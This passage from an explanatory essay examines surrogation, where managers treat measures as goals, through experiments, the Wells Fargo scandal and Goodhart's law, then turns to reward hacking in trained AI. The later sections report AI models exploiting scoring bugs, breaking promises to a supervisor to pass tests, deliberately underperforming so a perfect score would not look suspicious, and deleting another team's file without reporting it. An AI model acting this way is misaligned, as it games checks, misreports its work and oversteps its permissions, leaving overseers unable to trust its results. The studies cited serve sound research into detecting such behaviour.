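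The explanation that people have stopped thinking about a measure's purpose also accounts for the role of the environment. A manager in a stable market may be allowed to revise the measures, but nothing prompts them to. In other markets, changes in customers' tastes repeatedly raise the question of whether the measures still fit. The explanation wouldn't work for managers who had never learned the purpose, because they couldn't judge whether a measure still served it.

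The result has other possible explanations. Permission to change a measure suggests that senior management doesn't consider it beyond question, so a manager may feel safer making a choice that lowers the score. Managers who can shape the measures may also feel more responsible for the strategy. To test the researchers' explanation, an experimenter could ask managers to review whether each measure still fits the strategy without letting them change anything. If the researchers are right, the review alone should work almost as well as letting managers change the measures.

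A relaxed atmosphere may be a poor substitute for this kind of review, because it doesn't require anyone to compare a measure with its purpose. That could be why the company's culture made no difference in Akinyele's experiment, although it was a small experiment and could easily have missed a modest effect.

In a real firm, a manager might also use this freedom to replace a demanding measure with an easier one. A firm that pays bonuses based on the measures would therefore need somebody else to approve changes, which would make the system less flexible. Frequent changes also bring back the problem of functional fixation. If the managers of a car company keep redefining "innovation score", people elsewhere in the firm may still read it the old way.

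### Withholding the purpose and giving it back

A direct test of lost knowledge would control what people know about a measure's purpose. An experimenter could give several groups the same customer survey and ask them to estimate how much each of several projects would improve satisfaction. One group would learn at the start what the survey was for and whom it missed. A second would learn the same things but make its estimates a month later. A third would never learn them. The experimenter would then give half the people in the second and third groups a one-line reminder to keep the survey's purpose in mind, and the other half a full explanation.

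If people had only stopped thinking about the purpose, the one-line reminder should improve the second group's estimates almost as much as the full explanation. It should do little for the third group, who have nothing to remember. If the full explanation made no difference to any group, lack of knowledge would not account well for surrogation. Murray's experiment suggests that this could happen. In the study of computer-chip workers, a message about why quality mattered changed how people divided their effort, but it also implied that management cared about quality, which could explain the change.

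To study what happens when people leave, the experimenter could pass the job along a chain of people. The first person would learn the measure's full purpose, do the job for a while, and write instructions for the next person, who would work from them and then write their own. The experimenter could see when the purpose disappears from the instructions. A target such as "keep the score above 8.5" is short and easy to repeat, so it may survive many more handovers than an explanation of which customers the survey misses. If the last person in the chain trusted the survey too much, the experimenter could give them the explanation to test whether its loss was the cause. If they went on trusting the survey too much, habit or a liking for high scores would be a more likely cause.

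Researchers have used chains like this to study how people inherit technology. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues asked people to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its spokes. Each person in a chain of five could see the previous person's last attempts. The wheels got faster along the chain, but later participants understood no better than earlier ones why some wheels were fast.

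People can therefore improve a practice without understanding it, at least when they can see how well it works. The participants measured the wheel's speed, which was what they wanted to increase. A manager who inherits a customer survey sees only the score. Without knowing what the survey misses, the manager cannot tell when a better score no longer means happier customers.

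## Telling the mechanisms apart from each other and from rational behavior

Following a measure is often sensible, even for someone who knows exactly what it misses. If a manager pursues high survey scores, an experimenter has to rule out more ordinary reasons before concluding that the manager has mistaken the score for satisfaction or has come to value high scores for their own sake.

### Good reasons to follow a measure

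The manager may take the survey as a hint about what senior managers want. Surveys cost money, and senior managers could have measured something else, so a manager who starts receiving a satisfaction score every month can reasonably conclude that they want it to rise. The manager may then pick project A, which does more for the score, over project B, which does more for customers, because that seems to be the instruction.

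Or the manager may decide that finding the better project isn't worth the trouble. Suppose reading the customer interviews takes a day, and in one decision out of ten it reveals that the lower-scoring project would raise satisfaction by 1 point more. Reading them then gains an average of 0.1 points per decision. If the manager could do more good by spending the day on something else, the best policy is to go by the scores and be wrong one time in ten. An observer who saw only one of the wrong decisions would think the manager was confused.

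The manager's prospects may also depend on the score. An experimenter can easily remove a bonus, but in a firm, the people who decide promotions usually still see the score.

| Why the manager follows the measure | If the bonus ends | If the boss says the measure is unimportant | If the construct becomes easy to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| It hints at what the boss wants | Continues, unless ending the bonus is a hint too | Stops, if the manager believes the boss | Continues, if the boss seems to want the score itself |
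| Thinking about the construct costs too much | Continues | Continues, because the score is still the cheapest guide | Stops |
| Pay or promotion depends on it | Stops, unless promotion still depends on it | Stops, if the manager believes the boss | Stops only if the boss can observe the construct and rewards it |

The last column depends on who observes. In Bentley's experiment, the chess players could see the boards but their boss could not, so they had good reason to bet on extra pieces.

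Attribute substitution makes much the same predictions as the effort of thinking, because people who substitute also do better when the construct is easy to assess. But the two explanations should produce different estimates. A manager who skips the interviews but understands the survey expects a gain of 5 points from project A, while one who substitutes expects a gain closer to 10. A manager who has come to value high scores for their own sake also expects 5, but may keep choosing A in all three situations.

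### What earlier experiments rule out

Participants in Choi and colleagues' 2012 experiments favored the measure without a bonus, and even when this was somewhat against their own interest. Pay can't explain that, and neither can career concerns, because the company was invented. But participants may have taken the measure as a hint, or thought that too little was at stake to justify more effort. The effort of thinking could also explain why participants in Choi and colleagues' 2013 study surrogated less when they had selected the strategy, since people who care more about a strategy have more reason to think about it.

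Black and colleagues told participants that a measure would count no more than others toward their pay, which came close to declaring it unimportant. But participants could still have taken its presence as a hint that it mattered. An experimenter could remove the hint by letting participants watch a coin toss decide which measure they receive, but nobody appears to have tried this.

The chess experiment is the hardest to explain as rational behavior. In the last phase, players had no boss to please. Studying a board took the same effort in both groups, so effort can't explain why only one group kept its bias. If the players in that group had just stopped looking carefully at the boards, that would also be a mistake, because their own results depended on it.

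In a field experiment reported in *Information, Incentives, and Attention*, Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang varied whether store managers in a large retail chain received information about a profit metric, and whether they received performance pay based on it. Each raised profits significantly. In standard economic theory, each should also make the other more effective, since a manager with a bonus has more use for the information, but the experiment found no sign of this. Manthei and colleagues think that both worked by directing managers' attention. Managers could also have taken either one as a message that the chain wanted more profit. That inference would have been correct, since a retailer does want profit, but the same response to a poor measure would look like surrogation.

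### Pay and culture at a water plant

In the water treatment experiment, Akinyele varied both pay and what the 80 participants knew about their superiors' wishes. All nine treatments met the quality standard, but a consultant had warned that they might lower water quality, which could harm very old, very young or ill residents. Participants on fixed pay received $5 on top of their participation fee, and the others received a share of the savings.

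Half also read that the city council was controlling and rigid and wanted the largest savings the standard allowed, whatever the consultant said. The rest read that the council was flexible and would take warnings into account. The table shows each group's average choice on a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers mean more surrogation by the study's measure.

| Pay | Controlling council | Flexible council |
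|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4.85 | 4.26 |
| Share of the savings | 7.20 | 6.76 |

The kind of pay moved choices by about 2.4 points, or one standard deviation (p < 0.001). The description of the council moved them by about half a point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.345), and its effect did not differ significantly between the two kinds of pay (p = 0.891).

Akinyele treats the description as a matter of culture, but it also told half of the participants that their superiors wanted large savings. If people follow measures mainly to please the boss, this should have affected their choices, especially among those on fixed pay, who had nothing to gain either way. Participants had absorbed the description, since the two groups gave average ratings of 6.35 and 2.58 when asked how far they agreed that the council was controlling and rigid. The result is therefore evidence against this explanation,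 but weak evidence, because with 40 people per group the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 1.5 points or more.

The effect of pay could just be gaming. Akinyele suggests that managers may surrogate consciously, because they care only about their metrics, or subconsciously, because of pressure. The conscious kind is probably gaming. To distinguish it from the subconscious kind, the experimenters would have had to ask participants how safe they thought each treatment was.

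### Dashboards that replace the strategy on purpose

Some executives want their staff to treat measures as the strategy. *Synthesizing enterprise data to strategically align performance* (Reinking, Arnold and Sutton, 2020) reports interviews with 27 executives and middle managers about dashboards, the screens on which firms display their main figures. It concludes that executives design dashboards to produce surrogation. *The Diffusion of Digital Dashboards* (Reinking, 2013), a doctoral dissertation, describes what appear to be the same interviews in more detail.

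The dissertation uses credit quality as one example. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but judging this is complicated, so executives give lending managers simpler things to check, such as a borrower's cash flow and credit score. Reinking argues that lending managers need to understand only these criteria, not the thinking behind them. A manager at a multinational financial institution made a similar point about an office clerk in Japan, who would hardly care about "some corporate strategy that is hatched in New York". The clerk cared about getting trade tickets right because mistakes lowered the clerk's score. Making fewer mistakes also served the strategy, which was to keep costs low.

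This clerk is doing the job as the executives designed it. Whether the clerk has never heard of the strategy or knows all about it and leaves it to them, following the measure is compliance. The executives aren't confused either, since they chose the measure as a stand-in and can replace it. Surrogation in the psychological sense requires someone to lose sight of the difference between accurate tickets and low costs, and the interviews don't test for that. Changing the measure might test for it, because staff who are only complying should switch as soon as the boss announces a new one, while those who believe in the old measure, or have grown fond of it, should be slower to give it up.

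Reinking considers intentional surrogation good for a firm at its lower levels, and notes that Choi and colleagues had acknowledged that surrogation might do no harm among employees who make no strategic decisions. This is plausible as long as the executives choose good measures and circumstances don't change much. But a lending manager who knows only the criteria would struggle to notice a borrower who meets all of them and is still a bad risk.

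The interviews are limited evidence of what executives intend. Seven of the 27 managers didn't use dashboards, only about 40% of the cases involved dashboards with measures linked to strategy, and several of the plainest statements of intent come from one person. Reinking also chose the first interviewees for convenience. In a follow-up survey of 323 middle and upper managers, Reinking, Arnold and Sutton (2020) found strong support for the model they had built from the interviews. But the managers rated their own and their firms' performance, so the survey can't show that the dashboards improved actual performance.

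Other managers keep the strategy in mind while working to a set of measures. FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics* summarizes two case studies of medical device companies, where managers struggled to reconcile competing demands for low cost, high quality and good service without forgetting the goals behind them.

### Who was confused at Wells Fargo?

Management writers often present the Wells Fargo scandal as surrogation. The bank said its strategy was to build lasting relationships by selling customers the products they needed. It measured success by cross-selling, the average number of products per household. Between 2002 and 2016, its staff opened millions of accounts and other products without customers' permission.

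The staff who did this knew that the accounts were fake. According to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, whose facts the bank admitted in 2020, they forged signatures, created PINs to activate debit cards that customers hadn't asked for, and moved customers' money between accounts to make new ones look real. People at the bank called this "gaming". Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, mentions a branch manager whose teenage daughter had 24 accounts. Anyone opening accounts like these could hardly have thought that they built relationships with customers.

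Career prospects seem to have mattered more than bonuses. In the first quarter of 2012, a banker could earn $250 for making about nine qualifying sales a day and $800 for making 13. But lawyers for the directors reviewed 1,341 records of employees who had resigned or lost their jobs, and found that employees often blamed pressure to meet sales goals and seldom mentioned bonuses. Employees may have preferred to blame their bosses, but other evidence in the investigation supported their account. So ending the bonus but keeping the goals might have changed little.

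Senior leaders of the bank's retail division also knew about the fake accounts. In 2004, a manager in the bank's investigations unit called the problem a "growing plague". Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the division, warned in an email that year that looking at one metric alone invites "low value, unfunded bad cross sell". She understood that the measure could rise without benefiting the bank or its customers. The division's leaders later developed another measure that counted only products customers had used. They recognized that as many as 10% of the accounts in the published figure had been idle for a year. They never released the new measure, partly because they feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

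People can know that a measure has flaws and still trust it too much. The division's managers called unwanted products "slippage" and considered some of it a normal cost of doing business. Many witnesses said one senior leader considered it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. This may have been a calculation about profit, an honest overestimate of how much good the sales did, or an excuse. Some executives' pay depended partly on cross-selling, and the bank presented the cross-selling figure to investors as proof of its success, so these executives had reason to defend the figure whatever they believed.

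The chief executive, John Stumpf, is more likely to have been really confused. In 2013, he learned that the bank was firing about 1% of the division's employees each year for sales violations, and took this as good news because he thought it meant the other 99% were behaving properly. But the 1% included only those who had been caught. The same year, he credited Tolstedt's leadership for "record cross-sell". The figure rose by 0.11 products per household that year, but the bank later admitted that 0.04 of this came from adding another product to the count and the rest from products that customers hadn't used for at least a year.

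Stumpf also relied on good results from customer surveys. Yet in a 2015 email, he wrote that about two-thirds of the employees fired for gaming had been evading the bank's monitoring, for example by changing phone numbers. Some staff did this to stop the bank from surveying customers who might complain. Stumpf therefore had a reason to doubt the surveys and doesn't seem to have used it, much as people who know the air is hazy still misjudge the distance to a mountain. But he insisted in the same email that the problem was "not systemic", and he had championed the sales culture for years and had a reputation for not wanting to hear bad news. Self-justification or self-interest could therefore also explain what he wrote.

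We can't tell from the outcomes which of these explanations is right, because a fake account raises the cross-selling figure whatever anyone believes about it. The share of new checking and savings accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then passed 95% by 2016 as the bank eased its sales goals and tightened controls. That improvement doesn't settle the question either, because both staff who were gaming the figure and staff who sincerely believed in cross-selling would have responded to those changes.

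The bank's response to its customers is also ambiguous. According to a Republican staff report for the House Committee on Financial Services, surveys in 2009 showed that customers were annoyed by constant offers of more products, but the division kept its strategy. Its leaders may not have seen the conflict, or they may have seen it and preferred the sales.

The documents are also limited evidence of what people thought. Tolstedt declined to speak to the directors' lawyers, and the directors were investigating a failure that had happened under their own oversight. It would have been more revealing to ask the division's leaders, before anyone counted, what share of the products customers had used in the past year. Leaders who guessed nearly all of them would have trusted the measure too much, while those who guessed 90% would have understood it and had some other reason for promoting it.

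### How to isolate each mechanism

In the table, "partly" means that an experiment made a similar change but left another explanation open.

| Mechanism | What it predicts | What would isolate it | Has anyone done this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute substitution | Estimates of the construct stay close to the score, however accurate the measure is | Vary the measure's accuracy and people's mental load | Not with measures of strategy |
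| Concreteness | People surrogate less when the goal is easy to picture | Give people an abstract or a concrete version of the same goal | No |
| Pull of numbers | Information gets more weight as a number | Switch which information is a number | Yes, by Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, but mostly with separate goals |
| Self-justification | People trust a measure more after distorting their work to raise it | Vary the pressure to distort, remove it, then ask about beliefs | Partly, by Bentley, who inferred beliefs from bets |
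| Acquired value | People estimate the construct correctly but still choose the high score | Reward high scores for some people, stop, then compare estimates with choices | Not with managers |
| Lost purpose | An explanation of the measure reduces surrogation | Withhold the purpose, then supply it | No |
| Hint from the boss | People stop following a measure that arrived by chance | Choose the measure by a visible coin toss | Partly, by Black and colleagues |
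| Cost of thinking | People follow the measure less when the construct is cheap to check | Vary the cost of finding out about the construct | No |
| Pay or career | People stop when nothing depends on the measure | Remove every reward for it | Largely, by Choi and colleagues and Bentley, and the behavior persisted |

Several mechanisms could operate at once, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the rest. A manager might accept a hint from the boss that a measure matters, save time by not checking whether it does, and come to enjoy high scores a year later.

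### How good the evidence is

Only a handful of articles report experiments designed to measure surrogation, and Bill Tayler co-wrote four of them: the 2012 and 2013 studies with Choi and Hecht, the 2022 study with Black and others, and the brain-imaging study. Others have worked separately, including Bentley, Akinyele, and Chang, Cheng and Wang in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*. Most of them tested a new cause or remedy rather than repeating an earlier experiment. Akinyele's experiment comes closest to replicating the finding on pay, but gaming could explain its result.

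No large, preregistered study seems to have replicated the basic surrogation effect. This matters because construal level theory and dissonance theory both did badly in large replications, after dozens of smaller studies had appeared to support each. The surrogation experiments may hold up better, but there are too few to tell. Research on the pull of numbers has stronger evidence because its main experiments were large and preregistered, but few of them involved a measure that stood for something else.

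In laboratory tasks, the experimenter knows the right answer, but some of the innocent explanations are more plausible than they would be in a firm. An online worker who will never meet an invented company's customers has little reason to think hard about their satisfaction. Participants may also suppose that the experimenter showed them a measure because they were meant to use it. Real managers have more reason to care about the construct and more time to discover a measure's flaws, so they might surrogate less. But they also see the same score every month, have colleagues who take it seriously, and may have spent years defending it.

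Existing field evidence can't settle which of these influences is stronger. Manthei and colleagues measured profit, Reinking and colleagues recorded managers' opinions, and the investigators at Wells Fargo were looking for misconduct. None of them compared what managers believed about a measure with how accurate it was. A firm could do this fairly cheaply. Before interviewing a sample of customers at length, it could show branch managers their latest survey scores and offer a small prize for accurately predicting the interview results. If managers consistently predicted bigger differences between branches than the interviews showed, they would be giving the survey too much weight. If their predictions were right but they still put the score first, the firm would have to look for an explanation in what it rewards or what the managers have come to want.

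## Systems trained to maximize a score

The explanations so far all concern people who could tell a measure from its construct if they tried. A machine optimizer is a computer system that is trained, or that searches, to make a numerical score as high as possible. It can raise the score without achieving what the score is meant to measure, even when none of those explanations applies. Anthropic, an AI company, gives the example of a system that learned to play a boat-racing video game with rewards at checkpoints along the course. The system never finished the race, because it could score more by circling the checkpoints endlessly.

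If the score was the system's whole objective, the system had no separate concept of a well-run race for the score to replace, so it was neither surrogating nor gaming the measure. Engineers call this behavior reward hacking, meaning that a trained system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Like operational distortion, the term describes behavior without implying a cause.

### Choosing by an imperfect score

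A search for high scores can fail for purely statistical reasons. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same sum as the statistical benchmark, with G for the true goal:

M = G + error

As someone keeps a smaller and smaller share of the options, always those with the highest M, what happens to G depends on how common extreme errors are.

Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 programs in each of three cases, and their true quality always has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. In the first case, quality and error are both normally distributed with the same variance, so the correct weight on the score when estimating quality is 0.5. In the second, half the programs have a quality of 10 and the rest have a quality of 0. Each program's score equals its quality, except that ten programs contain a loophole that adds 100 to 10,000 points. Five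 of those ten have a quality of 10. The third case is the same as the second, except that only one of the ten has a quality of 10.

| Programs the engineer keeps | Average quality, normal errors | Average quality, loopholes unrelated to quality | Average quality, loopholes mostly in bad programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Top 500 | 7.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Top 10 | 14.4 | 5 | 1 |
| Top 1 | 16.5 | about 5 | about 1 |

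With normal errors, choosing more strictly always helps, although quality rises only half as much as the scores do. With loopholes, being moderately strict works very well, but being extremely strict is useless, because a loophole can add hundreds of points to a score while quality differs by only 10. The engineer does worse than choosing at random only in the last column, where the errors depend on quality.

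El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove more general versions of these results. When errors follow a power law and the goal G has an upper limit, stricter selection first raises the average of G and then lowers it, eventually back to the average for all the options. Under a power law, huge values are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution.

Among the highest scores, the relation between M and G can even become negative. An option with low G needs a larger error to reach a high score, and power-law errors that pass a higher threshold tend to pass it by a wider margin. Suppose G lies between 0 and 1, and someone keeps only options that score at least 10. With one of the power laws in the paper, the remaining options with G = 0 average about 16.7, and those with G = 1 average 16, so picking the higher scores within this group tends to select worse options.

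Even a strong correlation between M and G offers limited protection. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for such errors, if the correlation is 0.99, choosing more narrowly than the top 14% can do harm. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A manager who compares five projects may never reach the range where the measure fails, but a machine that compares millions of options could easily reach it.

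When a measure's errors depend on the goal, there is no limit to how bad the result of maximizing it can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a simulated program that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever they have already seen. The measure was an estimate of the user's satisfaction, and its only flaw was that it underestimated this shift. Measured and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 settings of the program, but the setting with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting.

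They don't present this toy model as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems. Their theorems also concern choice among randomly drawn options, whereas training changes a system step by step and can lead it to loopholes that a random draw would almost never include. But the basic point needs few assumptions. A high score can come from quality or from error, and searching by score alone doesn't distinguish between them.

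### The same failure in brains and organizations

The same reasoning applies when the optimizer isn't a machine. John, Caldwell, McCoy and Braganza note that many fields have discovered something like Goodhart's law, and argue that these are all cases of one process, which they call proxy failure. A system with a goal can't observe that goal directly, so it rewards or selects others by a proxy. Whatever raises the proxy most easily then spreads, and the proxy becomes a worse guide to the goal.

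In colonial Hanoi, officials paid a bounty for rat tails, and people responded by farming rats. A peacock's tail is a proxy for a healthy mate, but it can grow until it burdens the bird. Dopamine signals in the brain help guide an animal toward what is good for it, but a drug can raise the signal while harming the animal. Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, extends the idea to culture and city planning, arguing that competition favors whoever pursues proxies most efficiently and so removes the variety people need to adapt later.

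One weakness of the argument is that natural selection has no goal, whereas the officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats. A biologist has to decide what the peacock's tail is "for" before saying that it has failed. Proxies also don't always become less reliable when they are optimized. Some biologists think that large tails remain a reliable sign of health because a sick bird can't grow and maintain one.

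We can also infer little about the cause in a particular case from a shared pattern. The rat farmers, unlike the peacocks, knew what they were doing. Someone who wanted to stop the farming could have paid for something harder to fake, but explaining the purpose of the bounty would have achieved nothing. For surrogation, the main lesson is that an organization can drift toward its measures even if nobody in it mistakes them for the things they measure. A firm that promotes the managers with the best survey scores will fill up with people who are good at raising those scores, whatever they believe.

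### What training adds besides the score

A chatbot or coding agent is harder to describe than the boat-racing system, because it has learned a lot about people before engineers train it on a score. In that training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The score is the objective of the training process, but the finished model may not pursue it.

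Training can make a trait more common even if the grader takes no account of it. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a joke, and that the model tends to joke when it knows the answer. The grader therefore approves 60% of answers with jokes and 40% of the others. If each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its approval rate, the share with jokes rises from 50% to 60%. In general, for this simple kind of selection,

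change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Here the covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, and dividing the first by the second gives the increase of 0.1. This is the simplest form of the Price equation, which biologists use to follow traits under natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the idea on a very simple model, a table of probabilities for a fixed set of actions. It kept the reward the same and varied only how closely a trait was correlated with it. Traits that went with high reward became more common, and those that went with low reward became rarer.

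A flaw in the grader can have a similar effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how one of OpenAI's automated graders gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of their answers to train later models, which then mentioned creatures excessively too. This could have happened without any model knowing that the grader favored such answers.

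Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, offers a general framework for such effects. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers mostly argue about these pressures in words. Van der Weij and colleagues want to find the ones that spread harmful traits so that developers can address the cause.

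A model might learn a separate trick for each kind of task, or it might learn to work out what the grader checks and provide that. The second trait matters most here, and *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a mathematical toy model, suggests that varied training favors it. Suppose a model goes through 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same task, a trick for that task can earn reward in all of them. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 tasks, the trick is useful in only 10 rounds, while reasoning about the grader can still help in all 1,000. In the toy model, even a general strategy that is very rare at the start comes to dominate if the training is varied enough.

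But doing what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it earns as much reward as reasoning about the grader whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Varied training should therefore favor reasoning about the grader only to the extent that graders make mistakes a model can anticipate.

### Testing whether a model pursues reward

A model that came to pursue reward for its own sake would resemble a manager who has come to value high scores in themselves. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to detect something close to this. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. They faced the same problem as researchers who study managers, because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically when the grader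 rewards what the developers want.

Their solution was to change what a model believed. They trained one copy of it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which claimed that the grader preferred one style of computer code and that users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often they used a given style:

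gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when users prefer it

Højmark and colleagues needed the parties' preferences to conflict because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models guessed that the others would want the same thing. A model that used the style could then have been trying to please the user. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but it failed on three of four tests for the model trained to please users.

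The researchers then studied four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader's preferences more. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the difference in how much the models followed each party's preferences changed much less, so the later versions hadn't just become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

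Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents said the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

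| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise nearly 90% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task made little difference. Most of the gap came from the copy that learned the grader rewarded honesty. That copy mostly kept its promise even though, according to the documents, the leadership preferred it to finish the task. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

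This is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. It is weaker evidence that the model had acquired anything like a value. OpenAI notes in its post about the research that a model may value the grader's approval for itself or pursue it for another reason, such as avoiding modification. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

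A test modeled on the devaluation experiments with rats could show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or only to avoid being modified. Researchers could train further copies of the model on documents saying that grades would no longer affect it in any way. A copy that sought approval only to avoid modification should then stop seeking it, while one that sought approval for its own sake should continue.

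It is also unclear how widespread reward-seeking is. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that others had trained to reward-hack. In one, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was only 15 points, compared with 2. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect didn't replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The study was one person's course project, and Olmo's training differed from o3's, but the result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

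### Whether models know what their designers wanted

A model is gaming its reward if it knows what its designers wanted and hacks the reward anyway. "Knows" here means, loosely, that the model can state what they wanted and uses this in its reasoning. A model that hacks its reward without any information about its designers' wishes is like the boat-racing system.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task setup. When METR asked about these strategies, the models disavowed them and showed awareness that users wouldn't want them.

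This alone doesn't show that the knowledge played any part in the cheating. A model might condemn cheating when asked about it without using that knowledge while working on a task. If so, reminding the model of the designers' intent before it starts should help. One set of figures in MIRI's survey shows no such benefit. Reward hacking occurred in 80% of attempts with the original instructions and in 95% with an added request to use only methods the designer had likely intended.

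*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a larger study, found that instructions do reduce cheating. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. Without a warning, 37.1% of the successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The rate at which models cheated fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest version, which listed the forbidden methods and said that cheating would mean automatic failure.

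Some of the original cheating may have been a misunderstanding, since it is reasonable to treat internet searches as allowed unless someone forbids them. That doesn't excuse the cheating that remained under the strictest instructions. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and models shifted from searching the web to probing the system that ran the test. A stricter prompt led four models to cheat more.

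The British government's AI Security Institute also separates forbidden methods from unexpected ones, counting a model as cheating only if it leaves the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An automated monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions, but probably misses some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them, and Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions that it treated as acceptable.

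The first is clearly gaming, but the second is less clear, because a model that accepts its own exception may not represent its behavior as going against the designers' wishes.

Højmark and colleagues quote even plainer reasoning. In one transcript, a late version of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then noted that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it admitted defeat, and decided to make the promise and break it. They also cite an Anthropic report in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model probably could not reason this way without information about what its designers would object to.

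The researchers chose these transcripts because they are striking. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of how it reaches a decision. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the instructions didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

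In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) varied what agents could learn about whether a cheat was acceptable. The 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents, built on six models, that could see their teammates' work. When there was no teammates' work to see yet and agents knew only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected".

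Agents who copied a rejected cheat could see from the label that it was unwelcome, although they may have imitated the example without giving the label much weight. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents who had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those who had seen no work from teammates. Agents who saw an accepted cheat may have concluded, perhaps reasonably, that the rules were loose and the designers would tolerate cheating.

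### How often current models cheat

Rates of cheating now differ widely between models. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests how often 20 models cheat while doing ordinary tasks as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

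| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The lowest rates show that a capable model can be trained on scores without cheating often. The differences among Google's own models suggest that how often a model cheats depends a good deal on how its developer trains it. But the rates are averages over scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so they don't measure how often a model will cheat in everyday work.

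The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with a scorer, but also if it crosses a boundary it should have respected, which is not always gaming. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. It may have known that nobody would want the file deleted, or it may have failed to consider who was using it.

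A low rate of cheating can also have more than one explanation. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognize a test of reward-seeking and choose the user's preference because they expect graders to reward that. Such a model could also do very well on a test of cheating. Researchers could check for this by training copies of the best-scoring models on documents claiming that graders no longer penalize cheating, then rerunning the same scenarios. If the rates stayed low, the models' good behavior would be less likely to depend on what they expect a grader to reward.

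## Human mechanisms in language models

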